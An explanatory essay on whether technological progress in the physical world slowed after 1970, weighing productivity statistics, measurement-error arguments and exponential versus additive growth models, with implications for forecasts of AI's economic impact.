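# Technological Stagnation and Exponential Progress: Has Innovation in the Physical World Slowed Since 1970, and What Does That Imply for AI?

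## The two claims and the argument between them

The stagnation hypothesis is that technological progress, especially in the physical world, has been slower since about 1970 than in the century before. Its proponents accept that computers and communications improved enormously over the same years, but think progress slowed in nearly everything else, including travel, energy, building, manufacturing, and medicine. The rival claim is that technology progresses exponentially, by repeated multiplication, and that the history of computing shows where the rest of the economy is heading.

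Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) draw on both claims. Some extend the growth trends in computing to the wider economy and expect enormous change within years. Others note that airliners got no faster over fifty years in which computing power multiplied, and they expect AI to leave the physical world much as it is.

### The slowdown according to Thiel, Cowen and Gordon

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the payments company PayPal, has argued since about 2008 that spectacular advances in computing hid disappointing ones in energy, transport, biotechnology, disease prevention and space travel. According to Fortune's *Peter Thiel's contrarian strategy* (2014), he blames this slowdown for the near-standstill in real wages since 1973 and for widening inequality. His venture capital firm, Founders Fund, put the complaint into a tag line: "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140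 characters." (At the time, 140 characters was the maximum length of a post on Twitter.)

Thiel placed the stagnation "in the world of atoms, not bits" when he spoke to the economist Tyler Cowen in 2015, in Conversations with Tyler's *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*. Bits are software, the internet and the mobile internet, while atoms include supersonic flight, space travel, new forms of energy, new medicines and medical devices. He attributed the difference to governments regulating atoms and leaving bits alone. He said a founder could start a software company for perhaps $100,000, while getting one new drug past the US Food and Drug Administration cost about a billion. He argued that repeated failure then discouraged newcomers, so students chose software over nuclear engineering. His dollar figures are rough, and they exaggerate the gap by comparing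 the cost of starting a company with the cost of finishing a product.

Cowen, who teaches at George Mason University, gave the slowdown its best-known name in his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*. In a passage that The Roots of Progress reproduces, he wrote that, apart from the internet, material life was not so different from life in 1953. People still drove cars, used refrigerators and flicked light switches. They had more and better things, but their lives were changing more slowly than people's lives had two or three generations earlier. He explained the slowdown with the image of low-hanging fruit. A society takes the easy gains first, and the remaining ones require more work.

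The most detailed case comes from Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, whose *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) covers almost 150 years. Gordon concludes that American living standards improved faster between 1870 and 1970 than they have since. After 1970, advances were concentrated in entertainment, communications and information processing, while progress slowed in food, clothing, shelter, transport, health and working conditions.

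Gordon's central measure is labour productivity, or output per hour worked. A country can raise its total output by working more hours, but to raise output per hour it needs better equipment, skills or methods, so economists watch this figure for signs of technological change. American labour productivity grew by 2.82 percent a year from 1920 to 1970 and by 1.62 percent from 1970 to 2014. Gordon finds a steeper drop in the growth of total factor productivity, a rougher but more direct gauge of technology. He doubts that anyone can repeat the great inventions of the earlier period.

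Writers differ a little on the starting date. Pethokoukis (2023), in *(Un)Happy 50th Anniversary of the Great Stagnation! But There's Hope!*, dates the start to 1973, after a post-war quarter century in which labour productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year. A few years' difference doesn't affect the argument, but it matters more that these figures are all American.

### Crawford's conversion and Cowen's later view

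Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, a newsletter on the history of technology, did not believe the stagnation hypothesis at first. A supercomputer in every pocket and a network connecting everyone on the planet seemed to him a decent substitute for flying cars. A systematic survey of the evidence changed his mind. That evidence included Gordon's productivity figures and American energy use per person, which grew for well over a century and then went flat around 1970. Greater efficiency explains some of the flattening, but efficiency had also been improving before 1970, while energy use kept rising.

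Crawford also compares the half-century from 1975 to 2025 with the one from 1875 to 1925. In the later period people gained the personal computer, the internet and the smartphone. In the earlier one they gained the telephone and the radio, as well as the electric power industry, the internal combustion engine with the car and the aeroplane, the first synthetic plastics and fertilisers, and the germ theory of disease with its effects on public health. He counts five simultaneous revolutions in the earlier period and one, or at most two, in the later. He also points to technologies that arrived and then stalled, including nuclear power, supersonic passenger flight and travel to the Moon.

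A count like this depends on how breakthroughs are grouped. In the Niskanen Center's *Reviving capitalist dynamism, with Tyler Cowen* (2024), the host, Brink Lindsey, suggested that the recent period had produced a single breakthrough of the old kind. Cowen wondered whether computers and the internet were one breakthrough or two, and whether AI was a third. He still thought the recent breakthrough was narrower than the earlier ones.

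In The Roots of Progress' *Clarifications on tech stagnation*, Crawford calls the stagnation hypothesis a claim about the past, not a prediction. He excludes global development from it, since the last fifty years have been excellent for India and China. People who accept the hypothesis expect quite different futures. Gordon thinks slow growth is permanent, Cowen thinks it is a phase, and Thiel, as Crawford reads him, thinks it is a cultural failing that people could correct. A forecast based on the hypothesis therefore also requires a view about causes.

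Around 2011, Cowen predicted that the stagnation would probably end within twenty years, once institutions had reorganised around the internet. In November 2020 he wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Is the Great Stagnation over?* (2020) that the prediction no longer looked so absurd, citing the first working mRNA vaccine, affordable solar power, SpaceX's rockets and GPT-3, an early large language model. A month later, in Marginal Revolution's *What might an end to the Great Stagnation consist of?* (2020), he judged the stagnation almost certainly over in the biomedical sciences and less obviously over elsewhere. By January 2024 he was dating it from 1973 to 2016 or 2017, and he cautiously told the Niskanen Center that it had probably ended.

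His evidence was mostly the list of advances, with vaccines at the top, and he conceded that the strong productivity figures of the time covered only a short blip. This is weak evidence for a turning point. Slow periods also produce impressive inventions, just fewer of them, so a list can't show that progress has sped up unless it is compared with earlier decades.

### Exponential growth, fast and slow

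A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. At an annual growth rate of g, output after t years is (1 + g)^t times its starting level. Over 50 years, growth of 2 percent a year multiplies output by 1.02^50, or about 2.7, while growth of 0.5 percent a year multiplies it by 1.005^50, or about 1.3. Both curves are exponential. "Stagnation" in this debate means slower growth, not zero growth, so the claim that growth is exponential does not by itself contradict the claim that it has slowed.

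| Annual growth rate | Multiple after 50 years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 1.3 | 139 |
| 1.62 percent (US output per hour, 1970–2014) | 2.2 | 43 |
| 2 percent | 2.7 | 35 |
| 2.5 percent | 3.4 | 28 |
| 2.82 percent (US output per hour, 1920–1970) | 4.0 | 25 |
| 41 percent (doubling every two years) | about 34 million | 2 |

The small gap between Gordon's two growth rates compounds, so after 50 years an hour of work would yield about 80 percent more at the earlier rate than at the later one.

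The last row is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles every 18 to 24 months. The row uses 24 months. Thiel discussed the law in "The End of the Future", a 2011 essay that *Whither Hence?* (2011) quotes at length, and granted that it had held for far longer than anyone expected in 1965. He saw no contradiction with stagnation, and arithmetically there is none, because a transistor count measures a component and not what people produce with it. Chips can improve by a factor of millions over the same decades in which output per hour only doubles.

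Believers in exponential progress therefore need more than the record of chips. The boldest of them say that the economy's percentage growth rate itself rises over time. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, raises this idea in the group's *Luis Garicano not so simple macroeconomics of AI*. He says growth looks exponential over the last 200 years but appears to accelerate over a much longer record. On that view, the decades since 1970 could be a pause in a very long acceleration. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, went further and proposed a law of accelerating returns. Thiel dislikes Kurzweil's charts mainly because he thinks they invite people to watch the future as if it were a film, when its course depends on what they do.

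A more modest defence looks at one technology at a time. Nintil's *The Great Stagnation* finds no general slowing in the public data on how fast existing technologies improve, and notes that batteries and solar panels have stayed on trend. It leaves open whether fewer new technologies now appear, which is close to what Crawford means by missing revolutions. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel’s Myth of Stagnation* (2025) objects to the contrast between bits and atoms, arguing that small advances often combine into large ones and that the internet and AI are already reshaping economies and government. That may be true, but it does not show that technology as a whole is advancing as fast as it did in 1920.

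Cowen draws a different lesson from the long record. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, he observes that North America has changed beyond recognition since 1600, yet its growth rate has been far from 2 percent in remarkably few of those years. He admits that he cannot fully explain why growth has been so steady. If the pattern holds, even very important inventions will sustain the usual growth rate rather than raise it, but Ho's longer record suggests that the usual rate can change.

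### The argument from stagnation to AI

The sceptical argument about AI runs as follows.

1. Progress in the physical world has slowed since about 1970.
2. It slowed because people had already made the easy discoveries, so that each further advance costs more.
3. AI faces the same limit, in its own development and in the discoveries that people hope to make with it.
4. Therefore nobody should extrapolate AI's recent gains into rapid change across the economy.

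Some sceptics reach the conclusion for a different reason. In *Heretical thoughts on AI by Eli Dourado*, the economist blames obstacles in housing, energy, transport and health that computers and the internet did not remove. One of his examples is clinical trials, whose costs have risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, mostly because of the industry's own dysfunction. He argues that the stagnation will continue, however good AI models become, unless people do the political work of removing such obstacles. The difference matters because a sufficiently able AI might make discoveries that human researchers cannot, but that ability would not secure a building permit.

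Whether physical progress slowed is largely a question of measurement. The evidence includes productivity statistics and records that don't depend on prices, such as how long people live, how fast they travel, and how many hours of work a house takes. The case for a slowdown would weaken if the statistics had missed a growing share of the real gains, or if the slowdown were limited to the United States. Answering Nintil's open question requires a different measure, a count of new kinds of technology over time.

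If progress slowed because the easy discoveries had already been made, researchers should need ever more effort for each improvement, in lightly regulated fields and permissive countries as well as in strict ones. If Thiel is right about regulation, progress should have slowed most where the rules tightened. Cowen believes that both causes contributed, along with many others that took effect at about the same time, which would make their separate effects especially hard to identify from the historical record.

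Even if the sceptics are right that the easy discoveries ran out, new ones may become available. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Cowen told the Niskanen Center that the stagnation arose because people exploit such a technology, as they did fossil fuels, until the returns diminish, and then have to wait for the next one. If AI is the next one, the exhaustion of the old technologies is no reason to expect little from it.

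The claim that AI faces the same limit needs two kinds of evidence. The first is how much more computing power and research labour each gain in AI requires, and how much of that labour AI can take over. The second is whether discoveries in other sciences are limited by a lack of intelligence or by something else. Cowen suspects something else in many fields. In Sana's *AI will change everything, just not all at once*, a 2026 podcast interview, he says that experimental data may be what is scarce, and that only sciences that can do without experiments would advance almost without limit. He expects AI to solve many of the Millennium problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, but doubts that this will do much for living standards until somebody turns the results into goods, which means getting past testing, regulation and public distrust.

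The conclusion about extrapolation depends on how fast an economy can absorb a new technology. *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Cowen's forecast that AI will lift American growth from 2 percent to 2.5 percent a year, not to the 20 or 40 percent that some in Silicon Valley expect. He expects a small boost because government, higher education, health care and nonprofits make up 40 to 50 percent of the economy and will be very slow to adjust. He bases its size on the United States between 1995 and 1998, when software and better inventory management added about half a percentage point to productivity growth. One three-year episode with a much weaker technology is limited evidence for that estimate. Cowen replies that the pace depends on people's capacity to adopt AI, not on its quality, and says he would raise his estimate at once if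 sluggish institutions began to rebuild themselves around it. He also believes the great stagnation is probably over, so his caution about AI does not depend on a shortage of discoveries.

"Rapid change" also needs a time span before evidence can count for or against it. Raising annual growth from 2 to 2.5 percent would be hard to notice from one year to the next, but over 50 years it would multiply output by 3.4 instead of 2.7. Cowen expects people to look back after 30 years and find that they have lived in two different worlds.

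## What total factor productivity shows, and whether it is measured correctly

Output per hour can rise without any technological progress. A farm that buys a second tractor, for example, may produce more per worker. Economists estimate growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by taking the growth of output and subtracting the part that extra capital and labour account for. They treat the remainder as a rough measure of technological progress.

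### How growth accounting works

The method, called growth accounting, begins with an assumed relation between inputs and output. In its commonest form, output Y depends on capital K (machinery, buildings and software), hours of work L and a level of technology A:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

The exponent α measures how strongly output responds to capital. If α is one third, 1 percent more capital raises output by about a third of a percent. Economists cannot observe α directly, so they assume that competition makes the owners of capital earn what their capital adds to production. On that assumption, α equals capital's share of national income, which is roughly a third, and labour receives the rest.

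In growth rates the multiplication becomes addition, and rearranging gives the formula for the residual:

TFP growth = output growth − α × capital growth − (1 − α) × growth in hours

Suppose that in one year output grows by 3 percent, capital by 4 percent and hours by 1 percent, and that capital's share is one third. Capital accounts for 4 × 1/3, or 1.33 percentage points of growth, and labour for 1 × 2/3, or 0.67 points. Together they account for 2 of the 3 points, so TFP grows by 1 percent.

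In the same figures, labour productivity, or output per hour, grew by about 2 percent. Capital per hour grew by about 3 percent and has a weight of one third, so it contributed about 1 percentage point, which economists call capital deepening. TFP growth contributed the rest. A country can therefore raise its output per hour for years by investing heavily, even if its TFP does not grow.

Careful versions of the calculation also weight hours by wages, so an hour of a dentist's work counts as more labour than an hour of a cashier's. This adjusts for labour quality, which rises when workers gain education or experience. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence’s Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a primer from the research organisation RAND, lists labour quality as a separate source of growth in output per hour.

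Such choices change the answer considerably. Robert Solow, whose 1957 article established the method, treated every hour of work as equal. He found that American output per hour had about doubled between 1909 and 1949, and attributed 87.5 percent of the rise to technical change (Block 2022, *Technology and Productivity*). The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA 2026) attributes a much smaller share of growth to TFP in its official accounts for 1997 to 2024. Output grew by 2.33 percent a year, of which capital contributed 1.10 percentage points, labour 0.58 and TFP 0.65. The results differ partly because Solow was explaining output per hour while BEA explains total output, and partly because BEA counts better workers and better machines as inputs. Comparing periods within one series is therefore safer than comparing figures across series.

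### What else is in the residual

Anything that changes output without changing measured capital or labour is counted in TFP. The economist Moses Abramovitz called it "a measure of our ignorance" in 1956, and *GDP per capita and TFP in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2017) still uses the phrase.

Recessions are the clearest case. When orders fall, a factory owner may keep skilled workers who would be hard to replace, but let them work at an easier pace and run the machines for one shift instead of two. Output then falls more than the recorded hours and machinery, so TFP appears to fall even though the factory's technology hasn't changed.

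Fernald (2014), in *A Quarterly, Utilization-Adjusted Series on Total Factor Productivity*, corrects for this by using changes in hours per worker, estimated industry by industry, as a proxy for changes in how hard people work and how many hours a day machines run. Nobody records effort or machine hours, but surveys do record hours per worker, and a firm that wants more from its existing staff will usually lengthen their hours and ask for more effort at the same time. The correction can reverse the sign of a year's growth. The San Francisco Fed, which publishes the series on its *Total Factor Productivity* page, reports TFP growth in the year to mid-2026 of 1.1 percent before the correction and minus 0.42 percent after it.

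Fernald removes the slow trends from hours per worker before he applies the proxy, keeping swings that last up to about eight years. His correction therefore matters a great deal for dating a turning point, but much less for comparing one half-century with the next. He also adjusts for changes in the mix of workers, because less skilled workers tend to lose their jobs first in a recession, and the higher average quality of those who remain would otherwise look like better technology. His quarterly figures still include the effects of monopoly pricing, shifts of resources between firms, and measurement error.

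Block, a sociologist at the University of California, Davis, thinks that trying to measure total factor productivity is misconceived. His example is the Japanese car industry of the 1970s and 1980s, which needed fewer hours of work per car than American firms did and made more reliable cars. He says the two countries' factories had similar equipment, and their workers had similar pay and skills. But the Japanese firms had parts delivered just in time, switched quickly between models and let any worker stop the line to fix a fault. Block asks how anyone could divide such a gain among capital, labour and technology when it came from how the firms combined them.

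This is a good reason not to treat TFP as a count of inventions, but a weaker reason to dismiss a slowdown in it. Better ways of organising a factory are also progress, and a long period with fewer of them would still be disappointing.

Block also argues that slow output growth may cause slow TFP growth, rather than the reverse. When demand grows quickly, managers look for ways to get more from the staff and equipment they have, which raises productivity. Economists call this pattern Verdoorn's law. On this view, governments that held down spending slowed output growth, which in turn slowed TFP growth. Block supports the argument with figures in which output, labour productivity and TFP fall together, but they would do so under either explanation, because statisticians compute TFP growth from output growth. His explanation also fits the timing of the latest US slowdown poorly. *Does the United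 States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?* (Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf, 2016) finds that TFP growth had already slowed sharply between 2004 and 2007, before the Great Recession.

### The American record since 1890

Gordon's TFP rates, as Block reports them, cover 1920 to 2014. For the decades before 1920, the table uses a trend that *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) estimates from a different data set. For the years after 2014, the table uses figures from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

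| Period | US TFP growth, percent a year | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 to about 1930 | about 1.5 | Jones and colleagues |
| 1920–1970 | 1.89 | Gordon |
| 1970–1994 | 0.57 | Gordon |
| 1994–2004 | 1.03 | Gordon |
| 2004–2014 | 0.40 | Gordon |
| 2015–2019 | 0.64 | OECD |

The top row is high relative to Gordon's because its data leave gains from education inside TFP, while Gordon takes them out.

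Gordon's TFP growth averaged 0.64 percent a year from 1970 to 2014, about a third of the earlier rate of 1.89 percent. This decline of 1.25 percentage points almost equals the 1.20-point decline in his labour productivity growth between the same two periods, so capital deepening and education together must have contributed about as much after 1970 as before. In accounting terms, the slowdown in output per hour therefore came entirely from the residual, TFP, and not from a shortage of machinery or schooling.

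The average for 1920 to 1970 hides a peak in American TFP growth. Bergeaud and co-authors smooth the annual figures to remove cycles shorter than about thirty years, and they find one large American wave that began after the First World War and ran through the 1950s. American TFP growth was already declining while Europe and Japan were catching up after the Second World War. The year 1970 is therefore a convenient place to divide the series, but it falls well after the peak.

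According to Byrne and co-authors, Gordon attributes the slowdown after 1973 to the unusual strength of the preceding half-century, not to anything in particular that went wrong in the 1970s. They also cite Fernald's earlier work on the Interstate Highway System, whose construction raised productivity growth substantially in the 1950s and 1960s. The effect was temporary because a country can build such a network only once.

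The revival in TFP growth that began in the mid-1990s came from computing and lasted about ten years. Makers of computer equipment improved their products very quickly, and then wholesalers, retailers and other users reorganised around them. Byrne and colleagues suggest that by the mid-2000s firms had already taken the easy gains: distributors had cut inventories and headcount, and offices had streamlined middle management. They note that after the Great Recession TFP continued to grow at its pre-1995 pace, which may be the normal rate.

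An economy-wide figure cannot separate digital industries from physical ones, but BEA's industry accounts partly can. Computer and electronic manufacturing made up about 1.5 percent of the American economy between 1997 and 2024 and supplied more than a quarter of its TFP growth. Adding computer systems design, publishing (which includes software), telecommunications and broadcasting, and data processing brings the total to 0.35 of the 0.65 points of TFP growth, or 54 percent. Retail trade contributed another 0.10 points. Construction subtracted 0.06, though economists disagree about whether flawed price statistics explain this. This is the pattern Thiel describes, but the accounts start only in 1997, so they can't show that physical industries once did better.

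### Europe and Japan

Bergeaud and co-authors, economists in France, find that the slowdown extended well beyond the United States, which makes American policy or American statistics a less likely explanation. Their comparable series begin in 1890 and cover the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom and a euro area made up of eight large members.

Europe and Japan went through the big wave later than the United States because depression and war delayed them. After 1945 they adopted methods that American firms already used, and their TFP grew very fast. Growth slowed from the 1970s onwards, though the United Kingdom was a partial exception, with steady productivity growth from the 1950s to the late 1990s. *Productivity trends from 1890 to 2012 in advanced countries* (Bergeaud, Cette and Lecat, 2014) dates an upward break in the American trend and a downward break in the euro area's to the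 mid-1990s. From the mid-2000s TFP growth fell in the United States, the euro area, Japan and the United Kingdom.

OECD figures that Block tabulates give the size of the recent changes, in percent a year.

| TFP growth | 1985–94 | 1995–2004 | 2005–14 | 2015–19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.79 | 1.35 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| France | 1.24 | 1.02 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| Germany | 1.78 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

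The strength of this evidence for stagnation depends on the period. A country that is copying its neighbour's technology can grow faster than the technology itself improves, but it must slow down once it has caught up. Some of the slowdown in Europe and Japan after 1970 happened for this reason, so it is weak evidence about invention. The slowdown after 2004 is better evidence because it also occurred in the United States, which had the least left to copy.

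Bergeaud and co-authors also try to explain the waves by schooling, the age of equipment, and the spread of electricity and computing, but at least half of the movement remains unexplained. In their estimates, an extra year of average schooling goes with about 4.9 percent more TFP. Average schooling rose by 9 to 11 years in these economies after 1890, which alone would add 44 to 54 percent to the level of TFP. They think an average of 13 years may be the ceiling, and the United States, Britain and Japan are close to it. *Total Factor Productivity in Advanced Countries* (2017), by the same three economists, reports that the slowdown after 1973 is still present after these adjustments and that the wave from computing was much smaller than the one from electricity.

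### Growth by constant amounts

In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) rejects the assumption, made in every comparison so far, that steady progress means growth by a steady percentage. He finds that TFP has grown by about the same amount each year.

If American TFP is set at 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.0245 each year since. That increase was 2.45 percent of the 1947 level. By 1970 TFP had reached 1.56, so the same increase was growth of only 1.6 percent, and by 2019 TFP was 2.76 and growth was 0.9 percent. The growth rate falls continuously even though the yearly increase stays about the same. If TFP had instead compounded at 2.45 percent a year, it would have reached 5.7 by 2019.

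In his main test, Philippon fits an exponential and a linear model to American TFP data for 1947 to 1983 and uses each to forecast 1984 to 2019. The exponential forecast ends far too high, while the linear one stays close to the actual data. In 23 countries, the exponential model's ten-year forecast errors are 30 to 60 percent larger than the linear model's. The American series has a single break in 130 years, around 1930, when the yearly increment jumped. He connects this break with the large-scale use of electricity.

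On this account, there was no break in 1970, and people see a slowdown because they compare the record with an exponential curve that it never followed. Taken literally, the stagnation hypothesis fails even for American TFP. The yearly increments since 1970 have been about as large as those between 1930 and 1970 and, in the estimates of Jones and colleagues, more than three times as large as those between 1890 and 1930.

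The percentage growth rate of TFP still fell, and under the linear model it keeps falling towards zero unless something raises the increment. The Roots of Progress accepts Philippon's evidence for the twentieth century and calls the result "a mathematical model of the Great Stagnation". In the model, living standards grow faster than TFP because capital also accumulates, and the yearly gains in output per hour keep getting larger in absolute terms. But the model does not support forecasts of a return to 3 percent growth.

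The models differ mainly in how much one discovery helps with the next. Philippon asks what would have followed if the boom of the 1930s had arrived twenty years earlier. Under exponential growth, the head start would compound and American labour productivity would be twice as high today, whereas under linear growth GDP would be about 15 percent higher. He finds the exponential result implausible.

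Several things weaken the finding, though none refutes it. Philippon's measure of TFP includes gains from education, so future increments may be smaller if schooling has reached its ceiling. In Fernald's series, which excludes those gains, the increments decline somewhat even on the linear test, although the decline is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The linear pattern also fails outside the United States. As a fraction of the 1947 US level, the euro area's yearly increment fell from 0.037 before 1990 to 0.016 afterward, and Japan's fell from 0.029 to 0.012. These declines are larger than one would expect from the end of catch-up growth. Sweden and Denmark, however, kept pace with the United States.

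The later paper by Jones, López-Salido and Philippon compares the two models more formally, using American data to 2022. It starts by giving the linear model a probability of only 10 percent and revises this with each year's data. The probability hardly changes until about the 1970s, partly because the jump around 1930 makes a series of straight lines look like a curve. By 1980 it is close to 100 percent, and it stays there except for a dip in the 2000s. The result of such a comparison can depend on what each model assumes about random noise, but the linear model also does better in a simpler comparison of forecast errors. The paper concedes that a curve bending upwards more gently than the exponential one would be hard to reject.

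In another version of the paper, Jones and colleagues call growth "conditionally additive", meaning that it follows a straight line only between breaks. In British data going back to 1600, Philippon finds breaks in the late seventeenth century and around 1830. Growth was faster after each, so it accelerated over the period as a whole. Philippon associates the breaks with general-purpose technologies. Computing did not produce a break in the American series, despite its effect on growth from 1995 to 2004, and neither model can predict whether AI will.

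### Why an error must grow to explain a slowdown

All of these series could be wrong in the same way, because they rely on price indexes that can miss improvements in quality. Statisticians usually know how much people spent on a product, and they use a price index, or deflator, to convert that spending into a quantity. If spending on telephones rises by 4 percent and the index rises by 1 percent, they record about 3 percent growth in quantity. If the telephones also improved in ways worth 2 percent a year that the index missed, the true figure is about 5 percent. Free services are harder to measure because there is no spending to deflate.

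Nobody in this debate denies that the statistics miss some growth. What matters is whether they miss more than they used to. True growth equals measured growth plus the error:

change in true growth = change in measured growth + change in the error

American labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1995 to 2004 and by 1.3 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. If the statistics missed half a point of growth a year throughout, true growth was 3.3 percent in the first period and 1.8 percent in the second, and the slowdown is still 1.5 points. Measurement error could explain the whole slowdown only if the statistics missed 1.5 points more growth a year in the second period than in the first.

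Those growth rates come from Syverson (2016), *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*. Syverson estimates that if productivity growth had not slowed after 2004, American GDP in 2015 would have been about $2.7 trillion, or 15 percent, higher, which is $8,400 per person. This is a cautious figure from a range of $2.4 to $3.5 trillion. If the slowdown is only a measurement error, Americans in 2015 were receiving about $2.7 trillion more in unrecorded benefits than in 2004.

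Syverson looks for these benefits in several places. If digital products caused the apparent slowdown, it should be largest in the countries that use or produce the most of them. Productivity slowed in 29 of the 30 countries with suitable data (Spain was the exception), and the size of the slowdown was not clearly related to the share of households with broadband or to the technology industries' share of the economy.

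Syverson then collects estimates of consumer surplus, which is the difference between what people would pay for something and what they do pay. Most of the new free services need an internet connection, so the value people place on the connection should include the value of those services. Estimates based on what households pay for broadband range from $17 billion to $132 billion when updated to 2015. A method by the economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow, which counts the time people spend online as well as the money, gives a much larger estimate. Syverson applies it generously, valuing nearly eleven hours a day of each person's leisure at the average after-tax wage. The gain since 2004 comes to $842 billion, less than a third of the missing output.

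For the industries that make computers, software and communications to supply the missing $2.7 trillion, their real output would have had to grow almost fivefold between 2004 and 2015. Officially, it grew by 64 percent. Their prices would have had to fall by 9.3 percent a year, rather than the 1.4 percent shown in the official index.

Syverson's last test compares national income with national output, which should be equal. If companies were paying staff to make products and then giving the products away, recorded income would exceed recorded output. It did, by an average of 0.4 percent of GDP a year after 2004. But the gap opened in 1998, in the middle of the productivity boom, and it came from profits, while wages fell. Syverson doesn't consider any of the four tests decisive by itself. The estimates of surplus seem the most persuasive, because they leave two thirds of the productivity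 shortfall unexplained even under assumptions that favor the mismeasurement argument.

### Correcting the prices

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf try more directly to correct the statistics. They had good reason to doubt the official price index for information technology, which fell by 6 percent a year during the boom of the 1990s and early 2000s but by only 1 percent a year after 2004, even though the industry was still improving its products quickly.

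Their corrections raise growth after 2004, but they raise growth from 1995 to 2004 by more, so the slowdown in labour productivity becomes slightly larger. This happens because the United States had stopped making much of this equipment. When an American firm buys a computer from abroad, correcting for the computer's quality adds as much to imports as to investment. GDP subtracts imports, so the correction leaves GDP unchanged. The errors in some prices had grown, but they applied to a much smaller domestic industry.

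The effect on TFP is even smaller. If computers improved faster than the statistics say, the economy produced more, but firms that used those computers also had more capital to work with. TFP growth is output growth minus input growth, so the two corrections largely offset each other. Correcting for equipment, software and a wide range of uncounted business investment makes the TFP slowdown of about 1.25 points a few hundredths of a point worse. Adjusting for internet quality, online shopping, globalisation and new methods of drilling for oil and gas shrinks it only modestly.

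The national accounts leave out some business investment, and this matters for AI. In Sytsma's example, they count $100 million spent on a factory as investment, but treat much of the same sum spent on developing an AI model and retraining staff as a running cost. Measured productivity can then look too low while firms are building such assets and too high later, when the assets produce returns. Because this error mostly shifts measured growth from one decade to another, it is unlikely to explain half a century of slower growth, but it could well explain a few weak years at the start of a new technology.

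The slowdown also appears where the statistics are most reliable. Productivity growth fell in about two thirds of American industries after 2004. The fall was especially clear in wholesale and retail trade, manufacturing and utilities, whose output is relatively easy to count. The economy's shift towards services that are hard to measure explains little of the slowdown. When Byrne and co-authors hold each industry's weight at its 1987 value, TFP growth changes by only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

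### What free goods are worth

The best reply to these calculations is that they are narrow in scope. GDP measures what people pay, and a free search engine or map can be worth a great deal to its users. Sytsma cites work by Erik Brynjolfsson and co-authors to argue that GDP largely overlooks the benefits of free digital services to consumers. In an earlier study, which Syverson summarises, Brynjolfsson and Joo Hee Oh used an extended version of the method based on time spent online, and valued the gains from free internet services at more than $100 billion a year, or about $320 per American.

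That is a substantial benefit for products with no price, but it is under 4 percent of Syverson's missing output. Even if such products had added a new $100 billion in each of the eleven years from 2005 to 2015, the total would be $1.1 trillion, about two fifths of the gap.

Byrne and co-authors doubt that such benefits belong in the comparison. People mostly spend time rather than money on social media, and the statistics have never counted the value of time spent watching television or playing football with one's children. They treat free services as something that households produce for themselves, outside the market. They grant that if technology is now improving leisure faster than it improves work, market productivity has become a poorer guide to how well people live.

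Official statistics may therefore understate gains in well-being. This does less to undermine the stagnation hypothesis, because valuing search engines and maps more highly would not change how fast aeroplanes fly or how much houses cost to build.

### New products, old products and the 1970s

Price indexes have another weakness that also affects physical goods. When a shop replaces one firm's vacuum cleaner with a rival's better one, price collectors cannot follow a single product from one month to the next. Statisticians often assume that the price, adjusted for quality, moved like the prices of products that stayed on the shelf. But products usually disappear because better ones have replaced them, so this assumption misses some of the improvement. Philippe Aghion and co-authors estimated the missing growth and, according to Bergeaud and colleagues, concluded that mismeasurement could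 explain at most one sixth of the fall in American productivity growth between 1996–2005 and 2005–2013.

The same weakness affected earlier decades. Gordon points out that American statisticians added video recorders and mobile phones to the consumer price index about a decade after they went on sale, when their prices had already fallen by some 80 percent, so the index missed nearly all of that fall. In the 1990s a commission under the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the index overstated inflation by half a percentage point a year or more because of quality change and new goods. Statisticians adopted many of its proposals before 2004, so the error should have been smaller in the years when productivity slowed. Gordon's book extends the argument to the century before 1970, when the statistics missed much of what electric light, running water and the fall in infant deaths did for ordinary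 households. He thinks a perfect measure would, if anything, make that century look better compared with the years since.

Most of these calculations concern the slowdown after 2004, but the stagnation hypothesis puts the start of the slowdown at about 1970. Free digital services can't explain a fall in productivity growth that began before the web existed, so some other error would have had to grow in the 1970s. The best reason to suspect one comes from the late Harvard economist Zvi Griliches, who observed that the slowdown after 1973 was greatest in industries whose output is hard to measure. That pattern could reflect a growing error or a real slowdown in services. Studies by Martin Baily and Gordon and by Daniel Sichel, cited by Byrne and co-authors, tested one possible source of error, a shift in the economy towards badly measured industries. They found that it explained little of the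 change in productivity growth up to the 1990s. The case against mismeasurement is therefore weaker for the 1970s than for the 2000s, so the records that need no price index deserve more weight.

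## Why life expectancy gains have slowed

Most of the disputes about productivity do not apply to life expectancy, because counting deaths requires no price index. In rich countries, life expectancy has generally kept rising, but more slowly than it did for most of the twentieth century, which fits Gordon's view that progress in health slowed after 1970. The slowdown is real, but it is a poor guide to how fast medicine is improving, partly because of how demographers calculate life expectancy.

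### Period and cohort life expectancy

Period life expectancy is how long a newborn would live on average if the death rates of one calendar year never changed. For Japan in 2025 it was 87.33 years for women and 81.35 for men, according to The Star's *Women top last year's global life expectancy rankings* (2026). But a girl born in Tokyo in 2025 will face the death rates of 2105 when she turns 80, not those of 2025. If death rates keep falling, she and her contemporaries will on average live longer than the published figure.

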